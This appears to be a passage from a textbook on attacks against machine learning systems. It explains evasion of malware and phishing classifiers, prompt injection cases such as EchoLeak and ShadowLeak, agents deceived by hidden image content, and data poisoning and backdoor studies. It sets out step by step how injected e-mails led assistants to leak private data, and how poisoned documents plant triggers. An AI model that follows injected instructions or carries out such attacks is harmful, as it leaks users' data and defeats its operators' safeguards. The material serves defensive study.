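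The software φ turns an object z into its features x, so that φ(z) = x. An attack in feature space finds a change δ for which the model misclassifies x + δ. A real attacker also needs an object z′ whose features are close enough to x + δ to fool the model. Finding z′ is easy for a digital image, because the attacker can set each pixel independently. For a program, there may be no general way to get from the features back to working code. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the *inverse feature-mapping problem*.

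They list four things that anyone designing such an attack should specify:

- **Available transformations:** what the attacker can add, remove or edit.
- **Preserved semantics:** what the object must still mean or do, such as stealing data.
- **Plausibility:** whether the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the attack survives ordinary processing, such as compressing an image or deleting unused code.

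Meeting these requirements often changes features the attacker didn't mean to change. Suppose a malware author wants to add a call to a harmless system function because the classifier associates it with safe apps. The call needs parameters and supporting code, which add more features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these *side-effect features* and write them as η. The modified object then has the features x + δ + η, where x is the original features and δ is the intended change. The side-effect features may help the attacker or undo the attack.

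They also prove that an attack on a real object can exist only if a successful attack exists in feature space under the constraints that apply there. They prove the reverse for an attacker who also knows how to produce every permitted feature change in a real object. This condition roughly holds for digital images but generally not for software. A robustness test in feature space may therefore count attacks that nobody can carry out.

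The test can also overstate the attacker's effort. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a linear classifier that detects malicious Android apps from the presence or absence of features such as permissions and web addresses. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and the attacker had full knowledge of both classifiers.

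The attack copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. Each piece sat behind a condition that was always false, so the copied code never ran and the malware behaved as before. The conditions were hard for analysis software to resolve, so it could not identify the code as unused and remove it. The attack selected pieces by how much they lowered the malware score, including their side effects, and limited the number of new permissions.

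Every malicious app that the copying tool processed without a software error evaded both classifiers. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features than evading DREBIN, but the finished apps had similar overall statistics in both cases. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features had overestimated the protection Sec-SVM gave.

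Phishing pages imitate a trusted site to collect passwords, so they must look right and work. In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked Google's phishing page filter by adding and deleting elements in a page's code without changing how the page looked or worked. They succeeded on every page they tried, in less than a second on average. Their black-box version used only the filter's score. The altered pages also got past Bitdefender TrafficLight in up to 81.25% of cases, though the researchers knew nothing about its internal design.

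The e-mail firm's filter raises the same problem. Its text model turns words into lists of numbers, and changing one of those numbers by 0.01 usually doesn't produce another word. A spammer has to replace a word, misspell it or add a sentence, and the customer still has to understand the offer. A useful test of the filter would therefore use edits like these and check that the altered messages still make sense.

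### Attackers who need to avoid notice

An attacker's easiest method depends on which methods the defender has already blocked, as the contest between advertisers and ad-blockers shows. Many ad-blockers recognise advertisements from a web page's code. Publishers respond by rearranging the code, and Facebook has repeatedly disguised the code behind its "Sponsored" label without changing the word users see. These changes don't fool an ad-blocker that examines the displayed page instead, so the advertiser has to change what appears on the screen.

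In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) attacked seven visual methods of detecting advertisements and reported 100% success. One method, *average hashing*, looks for the small logo that many networks put on advertisements. It shrinks an image to a fixed size and records a 1 for each pixel brighter than the average and a 0 for the rest. Two images match if few of these digits differ. Slightly darkening a pixel that is just above the average changes its digit, so an attacker can break the match without visibly altering the logo.

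Tramèr and colleagues reply to Gilmer and colleagues that ad-blocking is "a perfect example" of the small-change model. The ad-blocker runs in the user's browser, so the advertising network can download it and study its parameters. The network has to get a specific advertisement through and can't keep trying new ones until one succeeds. Users shouldn't notice the alteration, and the rules on deceptive advertising require the advertisement to remain recognisable.

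This example fits the norm limit much better than the stop sign does, because the attacker has a fixed starting input and a reason to keep the change discreet. But users never see the original beside the altered version, so a visible change to the background colour might also work, provided the advertisement still looks normal and satisfies the advertiser. The norm limit therefore describes one useful kind of attack but doesn't cover everything the network could do.

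Artists also make discreet alterations to protect their own work. *Glaze* (2023) describes a program that alters pictures before an artist publishes them, so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong style. Technically, the artist is the attacker and attacks through the training data. The program limits the alteration with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, instead of a plain norm.

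The survey in *Glaze* suggests that visible alterations make artists less willing to post their pictures but do not deter all of them. Of the 1,156 artists surveyed, over 92% were willing to post pictures altered at a limit of 0.05. At 0.2, where the alteration was clearly visible, 32.8% were still willing. The artists' ratings of the protection rose only slightly, from 93.3% at 0.05 to 96.1% at 0.2.

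Small perturbations give artists little protection if the other side can process the picture afterwards. Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). One of their methods added random noise to the protected pictures and then enlarged them with a standard tool before training a model on them. Paid online reviewers compared the resulting imitations with imitations trained on unprotected pictures, and Hönig and colleagues concluded that people could easily bypass all three tools. Most artists they approached declined to take part, so the judgements come from lay viewers.

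*Glaze* had reported over 85% protection against similar processing, but Hönig and colleagues tried a better combination of steps. They argue that the artist's disadvantage is inherent, because once someone has downloaded a protected picture, the artist can't change that copy, while the imitator can wait for a better method. Software can also detect alterations that people overlook. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) examined LightShed, a system that detects and reconstructs the changes made by Glaze and a related tool, Nightshade.

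### The 2018 judgement in 2026

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues wrote that they "were unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". They accepted that many attackers benefit from being less noticeable, because they can deny the attack or use it for longer. Since then, developers have released models that read images and then act for their users. This creates more situations where a person and a model look at the same picture and the attacker wants only the model to react.

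*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) gives one of the clearest new reasons for a norm limit. The target is a guard model, which checks requests to an AI service and blocks unsafe ones. The attacker alters harmless images so that the guard model classifies them as unsafe, then spreads them on public websites. The service then refuses requests from people who include these images. The attacker depends on strangers to deliver the attack, and they would stop sharing images that looked altered, so the attacker has a strong reason to keep ε small. However, the attacker can choose which images to alter, and most of the strangers will never see an original for comparison.

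Other recent work has a weaker reason for limiting the size of the change. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) altered images so that an agent would store a false description of them in its long-term memory. It kept the changes within an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The paper calls this the only realistic condition it tested, because the attacker controls only the pixels of uploaded images. But controlling only the pixels doesn't limit how much the attacker may change them. A limit makes sense only if someone looks at the image and would object to a visible change.

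Agents that browse the web from screenshots are also vulnerable. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which imperceptible changes to fewer than 5% of a page's pixels misled such agents 67% of the time. A seller who wants an agent to choose their product might prefer this to a visible trick, which human customers could also see.

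Attackers can also hide an instruction in a picture without keeping the change within a norm limit. Nagaraja, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, wrote instructions into ordinary photographs, choosing the region, letter size and colours so that people would overlook the text but a model could read it. They had only black-box access, and their best configuration under these restrictions changed the behaviour of GPT-4-turbo in up to 64% of attempts.

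*A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) goes further and hides an entire picture. Some image files contain a standard view and a *gain map*, extra data that a high-dynamic-range screen uses to adjust the brightness of each part. The attack uses the gain map to show different content on standard and high-dynamic-range screens. In one test, users asked agents to prepare newsletters or product catalogues using only images suitable for a general audience. The supplied files looked harmless in the standard view but showed sexual content on a high-dynamic-range screen. The agents relied on the standard view, except in two cases where unusually large files led Claude Code, a programming agent, to inspect the gain map and find the hidden content.

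These results weaken the 2018 judgement but don't overturn it. Several attackers now realistically need to avoid notice, and small numerical changes are one way to do that. But none of the cases requires an input that a person couldn't distinguish from the original when seeing both. A model that withstands every change within 8/255 could still follow instructions in faint lettering in a photograph, or approve a file whose second picture it never processed.

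## Attacks on the system around the model

The agents examined only the harmless standard view, so a more accurate image classifier wouldn't have caught the pictures hidden in gain maps. A weakness like this is a *system-level vulnerability*, which lies in the connections between a model and other components, not in the model's predictions alone. A model error is a wrong answer to a particular input. Developers can count errors on a test set, but a test set doesn't cover where real inputs come from or what other software does with the answers.

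A system can be insecure even if its model is accurate. Chat assistants send their answers over the internet in encrypted pieces, and encryption hides the words in each piece but not necessarily its length. Weiss and colleagues used the sequence of lengths to reconstruct answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out that this attack exploited no weakness in the model and only safer data transmission could stop it.

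A system can also be secure even if its model makes mistakes. Suppose the e-mail firm's filter gives a low score to a message with a malicious attachment. If the customer's mail program opens attachments only in an isolated environment, with no access to other files or the network, the wrong score does little damage. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) distinguish a model's robustness from security, which also depends on how an organisation maintains, checks and deploys the model. They argue that many companies would do better to redesign the system around a model than to pay for a robust one.

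### Flaws in deployed systems

Outsiders can rarely examine a company's models, code and configuration together. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and that making each model more accurate didn't remove them.

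Suppose the e-mail firm adds a second model that judges the sender's reputation. Each model wrongly passes 5% of spam, and their errors are independent. If a message has to pass both models, 0.25% of spam gets through. If passing either model is enough, 9.75% gets through. Under the second rule, about 2% would still get through if each model's error rate fell to 1%, and a spammer who knew how to fool one model could ignore the other.

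Cylance's malware detector had a similar flaw. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how researchers at Skylight Cyber got past the detector in 2019. They switched on detailed logging and discovered a second model whose approval overrode the main model's decision. They then combined malware with attributes of files known to be harmless, and the second model approved the result.

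Evtimov and colleagues also describe *cascading failure*, in which a fault in one component causes faults in others. Models often act on the outputs of other models. For example, one model might find the face in a photograph and pass it to a second model, which identifies the person. If the first model passes on a patch of wallpaper instead, the second may still return a name, although its developers never tested it on wallpaper. An attacker who controls such an input may be able to compromise the whole system. Even an accidental input of this kind can cause odd behaviour from which an attacker can learn how the system works.

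The researchers rarely succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all of a model's parameters. A system can take advantage of this by refusing further inputs after several suspicious ones. Such a lockout raises the attacker's *work factor*, the effort and resources needed to succeed. It would particularly hinder black-box attacks that estimate a gradient from thousands of queries, though an attacker could spread the queries across many accounts.

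Another weakness of physical attacks on video was their inconsistency. When the researchers showed specially made objects to a camera, the model's predictions varied greatly between frames. The attack nearly reached its goal in some frames and had no useful effect in others. Evtimov and colleagues suggest treating this inconsistency as a possible sign of an attack. If an object fooled a model in 60% of frames, and the frames were independent, it would fool the model in ten consecutive frames only about 0.6% of the time. The real figure would be higher because neighbouring frames resemble each other, but a system that waits for consistent predictions is still harder to attack.

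The standard security practice of rejecting invalid inputs before processing them proved difficult to apply. A web form can reject a telephone number that contains letters, but developers often have no clear rule for what counts as a valid photograph. A car should ignore a picture of a stop sign on an advertisement, yet the large collections of training images don't label pictures of objects separately from the objects themselves. Evtimov and colleagues found that the methods for checking inputs were less robust than the models they were supposed to protect. A developer can train another model to check inputs, but an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

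The second practice is to patch a flaw as soon as someone finds it. But other code may depend on a pattern in the model's outputs, so a new version can break that code. For example, if the e-mail firm's retrained model gives all messages slightly lower scores, the firm will deliver more spam if it keeps its two old score limits. In some of the systems Evtimov and colleagues examined, engineers had to run the old and new models side by side until the new one had processed enough data, so exploitable flaws often remained for a long time. The researchers recommend leaving the main model unchanged and putting separate defences in front of it, which engineers can update faster.

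Evtimov and colleagues don't name the products, count the flaws or describe any attack in enough detail for others to repeat it. Their account is good evidence that such failures occur in widely used systems, and it explains how they arise, but it can't be used to estimate how common or harmful they are. Nobody outside the company can check whether its engineers have fixed the flaws. The Cylance case supports one of the findings but doesn't provide the missing numbers.

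### A tax fraud that replaced the camera feed

The defence based on inconsistent video frames assumes that the attacker has to show something to a camera. Criminals in Shanghai avoided this when they defeated the face check on a government tax platform. The platform used a phone's camera to confirm a user's identity. MITRE's record of the case, which dates the scheme from 2018, gives these steps:

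1. The criminals bought personal details and high-definition photographs of other people's faces on an online black market.
2. They used the details to register accounts in the tax system.
3. They bought cheap customised phones and obtained modified versions of the Android operating system, along with a virtual camera app, which supplies a stored video in place of the camera's picture.
4. They used other software to turn the photographs into videos of faces that blinked and moved.
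5. They sent these videos to the face recognition service, which accepted them.
6. They issued invoices through the tax system in the name of a shell company.

One suspect said the phone's camera never started during the facial recognition check, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. The system instead received a prepared video and treated it as live footage.

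MITRE states that the criminals collected $77 million, but the South China Morning Post gives a similar figure, 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million), as the value of the fake invoices. People who sell fake invoices don't earn the amounts written on them, so MITRE's figure probably overstates the criminals' income.

The accounts also differ on who did what. MITRE attributes the whole scheme to two people. Yuan (2021), reporting on a press conference by the district's prosecutors, describes people who made the videos so that the invoice fraudsters could get past the check. The video makers had used the same method to help others defeat apps for government services, security, payments and shopping, and a court convicted them of infringing citizens' personal information. If Yuan is right, the invoice fraudsters could get the technical skill from someone else instead of needing it themselves.

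A bounded-perturbation analysis would have missed this attack because the criminals submitted the victim's face, which the model correctly matched to the victim's record. Such an analysis would look for a small change to an image of the criminal's own face that made the system accept the criminal as the victim, and would produce a robust accuracy figure for the face-matching model. A more robust model might even have helped the criminals, since small defects left by the animation software would be less likely to make it reject the video.

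The check that a live person was present gave a wrong answer, so the case includes a model error if a model made that check. A better-trained model might have caught these particular videos, but a phone the attacker controls can in principle send exactly the same data as a genuine recording, and no model that receives only that data could tell the two apart. The weakness is at the trust boundary between the phone and the server, where the server treated whatever it received as camera footage. To fix this, the server needs evidence about the phone and its camera as well as the picture.

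AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, classifies the attack as an "Adversarial Example". This label could mislead an engineer into choosing adversarial training, which does not prevent an attacker from replacing the camera feed.

Similar methods still work. Mitchell's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports a test by the biometric company iProov in which attackers used face-swap tools and a virtual camera to pass a remote identity check under a false identity. Some real thefts have been much smaller than the invoice fraud. The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought 1.95 million people's personal data and used face-swapping software to enter 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole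 15,996 yuan and was sentenced to four and a half years. It is unclear from the summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, whether he replaced the camera feed.

### Prompt injection

The tax platform couldn't distinguish a stored video from a camera feed, and language models have similar difficulty distinguishing instructions from other text. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of text. It has learned to follow instructions, but nothing in the sequence reliably marks which sentences are instructions. In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in the model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attack is *indirect* if the text reaches the model through a web page, e-mail or file instead of the attacker's own conversation with it.

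SQL injection exploits a related flaw in older software. An attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, or by checking that the data has the expected form. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that such checks don't work reliably for language models, because people can phrase an instruction in countless ways. Harmless e-mails can also contain instructions, such as a request to send a report by Friday.

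Prompt injection is a failure at a trust boundary, because text from a stranger enters a component that can act with the user's authority. The harm depends on what the model is permitted to do. Suppose the e-mail firm gives its analysts an assistant that reads held messages, and a fraudster hides an instruction in one of them.

| What the assistant may do | What the hidden instruction could cause |
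|---|---|
| Write a summary for the analyst | The analyst reads a false summary |
| Release held messages | The customer receives the fraudulent message |
| Search customers' mail and open web addresses | The fraudster receives private mail |

The model makes the same mistake in each row. A test that counted how often the model followed hidden instructions would give the same result for all three assistants, although only the third could leak customers' mail.

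Many people have already given agents broad permissions. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a report by Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their e-mail and 20% to financial accounts.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's e-mail and files. Researchers at the security company Aim Security discovered it. In their threat model, the attacker wants a company's confidential information but has no account there and can't ask Copilot anything. The attacker can only e-mail an employee who uses Copilot for ordinary work.

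The attack combined several weaknesses:

1. The attacker worded the hidden instructions as an ordinary business request to the recipient. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions didn't detect them.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the software retrieved the attacker's e-mail along with internal material. The model followed the instructions and put confidential information into a web address in its answer.
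3. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers overlooked one way of writing them.
4. The answer presented the address as the location of an image. The employee's program tried to load the image automatically, so nobody had to click on anything.
5. The program accepted images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the information to the attacker's server.

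Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click a link, though the employee still had to use Copilot in a way that made it retrieve the e-mail. The model's mistake made the attack possible, but ordinary web software carried the data out. If the Teams service had refused to fetch outside addresses, the automatic leak would have failed, but an employee who clicked a link in the answer could still have sent the information to the attacker.

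Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory in June, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection that extracted data from a production AI system, but it was a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers.

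The flaw's severity is also open to judgement. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. In both ratings, an attacker needed no account and no action from the user. These scores measure severity, so an engineer can't use either to estimate how likely an attack is.

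Reddy and Gujral recommend marking text from outside the company and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. This may help, but it depends on the model following that rule. They also recommend controlling access based on where content came from and tightening the list of approved web addresses. Ordinary code can enforce both, even after an injection has succeeded.

### Cases after EchoLeak

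Monitoring on the victim's side may not detect a leak. ShadowLeak, another case in *Compositional Threat Analysis*, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An e-mail contained hidden instructions for the agent to put private data from the inbox into a web address and visit that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in logs on the user's computer or company network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

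In 2026, a flaw in the system around ChatGPT was found to let different accounts share storage. ChatGPT runs code for each account in a separate *container*, an isolated environment that can't communicate directly with other accounts' containers. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that researchers at Check Point found an internal service that all the containers used to install software. The service let a container attach notes to a stored item, and other accounts' containers could read those notes.

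The researchers left instructions for the victim's agent in these notes. The victim also had to receive a prompt or shared conversation that told the agent to look there. In the demonstration, the agent answered the victim's question normally, but also collected data from the victim's connected Gmail account and sent it to the attacker's session through the same service. The attack needed both a model that followed the instructions and a gap in the isolation between accounts. OpenAI has since closed this route.

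The order in which a system performs its checks can also be a weakness. Researchers at Salt Labs tested Manus, an agent that can read a user's Gmail, by sending it e-mails with hidden instructions. When the instructions were in plain text, Manus recognised them and warned the user. When the researchers disguised them, Manus decoded them and ran them as code, and warned the user only afterwards. A warning that late can't prevent the harm, though it may help an investigation. The developers have fixed this flaw.

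MITRE's catalogue has a more precise record of a case involving the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's programming agent in a software project's automated workflow. Microsoft researchers showed they could extract secrets through it in a form that got past the model's refusals and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets. They reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. On 5 May, Anthropic blocked the agent's access to certain sensitive system files, a fix that didn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

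All of these were researchers' demonstrations, so they show what an attacker could do but not how often attackers do it. Such demonstrations are becoming frequent. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July, all through the same underlying flaw. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are also developing tools for indirect prompt injection.

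### Lessons from Microsoft's red team

A *red team* attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do. By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude from these operations that simple methods often work as well as attacks that calculate gradients, and sometimes better.

The red team often combined several weaknesses. In one operation, it used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a system's internal functions. It then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a program that called those functions, and ran the program to extract private user data. The team wrote all the prompts by hand. A test of the model alone would have missed the last step, because the data came from other parts of the system.

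In another operation, the red team exploited an application that used generative AI to process videos, without needing to fool a model. The application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing tool. The team uploaded a crafted video that made the server send network requests of the team's choosing, an attack called *server-side request forgery*. This is dangerous because machines inside a company's network may accept requests from the company's own servers that they would reject from outside. The developers updated FFmpeg to remove the known flaw and moved it into an isolated environment without network access to limit the damage if someone finds another.

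Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many of their red team's findings came from models and how many from the surrounding software. Of their five detailed case studies, only the video application concerns a conventional software flaw. The others deal with what models generate, such as dangerous instructions or biased pictures. The red team and most of the researchers who worked with Evtimov also belonged to the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies.

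Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that it will reveal any private information in that input. Better training and filters make an attack harder but can't rule it out. The researchers hope prompt injection will become like the buffer overflow, an old flaw in how programs handle memory that engineers have never eliminated but now largely contain with several layers of defence.

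For the e-mail firm, this means assuming that anyone who can send a message can control what the analysts' assistant writes. The firm could let the assistant summarise one message at a time, with no access to other customers' mail or the web. If an analyst has to open the original message before releasing it, a false summary alone won't get the message delivered.

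## Attacks through training data

Hostile messages can also do harm when the e-mail firm retrains its model each week on customers' reports. An attacker who poisons those reports doesn't have to evade the finished model, because they have influenced its training.

### Who can alter the data

The *data supply chain* consists of everyone who handles an example before a model trains on it.

| Who handles the data | Example | What they can alter |
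|---|---|---|
| Creator | Someone who posts a photograph or writes an e-mail | The content, before anyone collects it |
| Host | The owner of the web domain that holds the photograph | The content, at any time until the developer downloads it |
| Collector | The organisation that lists the photograph in a dataset | Which examples the dataset includes, and their captions |
| Labeller | A customer who clicks the report button | The label |
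| Keeper of the storage | An engineer with write access to the stored reports | Content and labels, after everyone else has finished |

One person can have several of these roles. A spammer who opens an account with the e-mail firm can create a message and also label it. The firm also depends on people it has never dealt with, because another organisation trained its downloaded text model on data the firm hasn't seen. (Some datasets come with code that runs on the developer's machine, but that is an attack through software, not through the examples.)

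### What poisoning can achieve

*Indiscriminate poisoning* lowers a model's overall quality. A rival of the e-mail firm could open many accounts and label messages at random until the filter became useless. *Targeted poisoning* aims to cause errors on particular inputs. A fraudster could mark messages that imitate one bank as wanted, so that the filter delivers later ones. To plant a backdoor, the fraudster could send messages containing an odd phrase and have accomplices mark them all as wanted, then add the phrase to any later scam to get it past the filter.

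The firm's weekly test would probably reveal indiscriminate poisoning, because accuracy on the fixed test messages would fall. It would reveal the other two only if the test set happened to include messages imitating that bank or containing the odd phrase.

It is hard to predict how much damage indiscriminate poisoning does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted. They compared the models' *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and found that the relative increase roughly followed

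Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the corrupted share of the text, and C and a are constants fitted to the measurements. In a simple mathematical model of training, a would be 2, because a small amount of poison moves the parameters away from their best values by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near a smooth minimum rises with the square of that distance. Cutting the poison to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. But the measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training, so a developer can't rely on this rule. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare examples are responsible, since a model that learns more from unusual data also learns more from poison. They didn't test backdoors, which need far less poison.

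### Content that changes after a dataset lists it

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways an outsider could get that access.

*Split-view poisoning* exploits datasets that are published as lists of web addresses. The collectors of a large image dataset often publish only the addresses and captions of the pictures, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each developer downloads the pictures from the original sites, perhaps years later. Some of the domain names will have expired by then, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the listed addresses. The captions stay the same because they are part of the published list.

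Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten datasets to see which were for sale. For $60 a year, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The following table shows what $1,000 would have bought in some of the datasets. The last column multiplies each dataset's size by the share for sale.

| Dataset | Pictures listed | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Approximate number of pictures |
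|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
| FaceScrub | 0.1 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 600 |

Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. When COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on domains an attacker could buy for under $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses.

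Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone still downloaded these datasets by buying six domains from each and recording the requests. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no pictures. They also trained an image model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. In 60% of trials, this made the model misclassify one chosen image as a particular object. In a similar test, they made a safety filter flag a chosen image as indecent in over 90% of trials.

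They then searched two datasets for earlier attacks of this kind and found none, although such attacks had been possible for years. One domain had changed owners and returned different pictures, but these were advertisements from a company that buys expired domain names.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

An attacker can poison training data taken from Wikipedia without controlling the site. Developers who train on Wikipedia normally use *snapshots*, complete copies that the site publishes on a fixed schedule. Editors undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes, but an edit that is online when the copying program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack *frontrunning poisoning*.

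The attacker has to predict when the program will copy a given article, because an edit made too late misses the snapshot and one made too early may be reverted before the article is copied. Wikipedia publishes the start time of each snapshot, and the program copies articles in the same order and at nearly the same speed each time, so the attacker can estimate the time from an earlier snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copying. They calculated that, with the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would get into the snapshot. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

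Carlini and colleagues calculated these figures from public records and, for ethical reasons, made no edits themselves. They expect that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive IP addresses would prevent anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the site. The effect on a model also depends on how much of its training data comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia provided over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018. But it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent training collection, so 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would be about 0.004% of that collection.

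### The fixed-count result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence against researchers' long-held assumption that an attacker has to control a certain percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, a share of 0.004% would seem negligible, and larger models would be safer because developers train them on more text. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch and varied the amount of clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed.

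Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions and repeated every combination three times.

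Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor worked if a model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by the rise in perplexity when the trigger was present, and counted a rise above 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

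The 250 documents contained about 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. Their share of the training data was therefore:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% |

The attacker needed no more than 250 documents at either model size. If the attacker had needed the same share of the training data at both sizes, the larger model would have taken about 5,400.

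Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even though their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

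These fine-tuning results suggest that a few hundred false reports could affect the e-mail firm's filter even among thousands of honest ones. The firm can't assume that the same numbers apply to its filter, but it should monitor the number of suspicious reports as well as their percentage.

Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cautions that success with gibberish doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to steal data. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

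### Tests of the result in 2026

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and whether the backdoor would survive later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

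The trigger was either a rare string, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, or ordinary text that could appear in the user's own request. Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once.

| Model size | Success with ordinary text | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
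| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Developers therefore can't rely on clean fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

The poison amounted to about 100 million tokens, much more than in the fixed-count study. When Hu and colleagues reduced it to 2,500 documents, the largest agent still issued the command, but on only 1.4% of prompts with the rare string. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. This suggests that an attacker needs more poison for a complex behaviour that has to survive later training. However, the 1.4% figure is only a rough indication, because it comes from a single training run and an intermediate amount of poison gave a lower rate.

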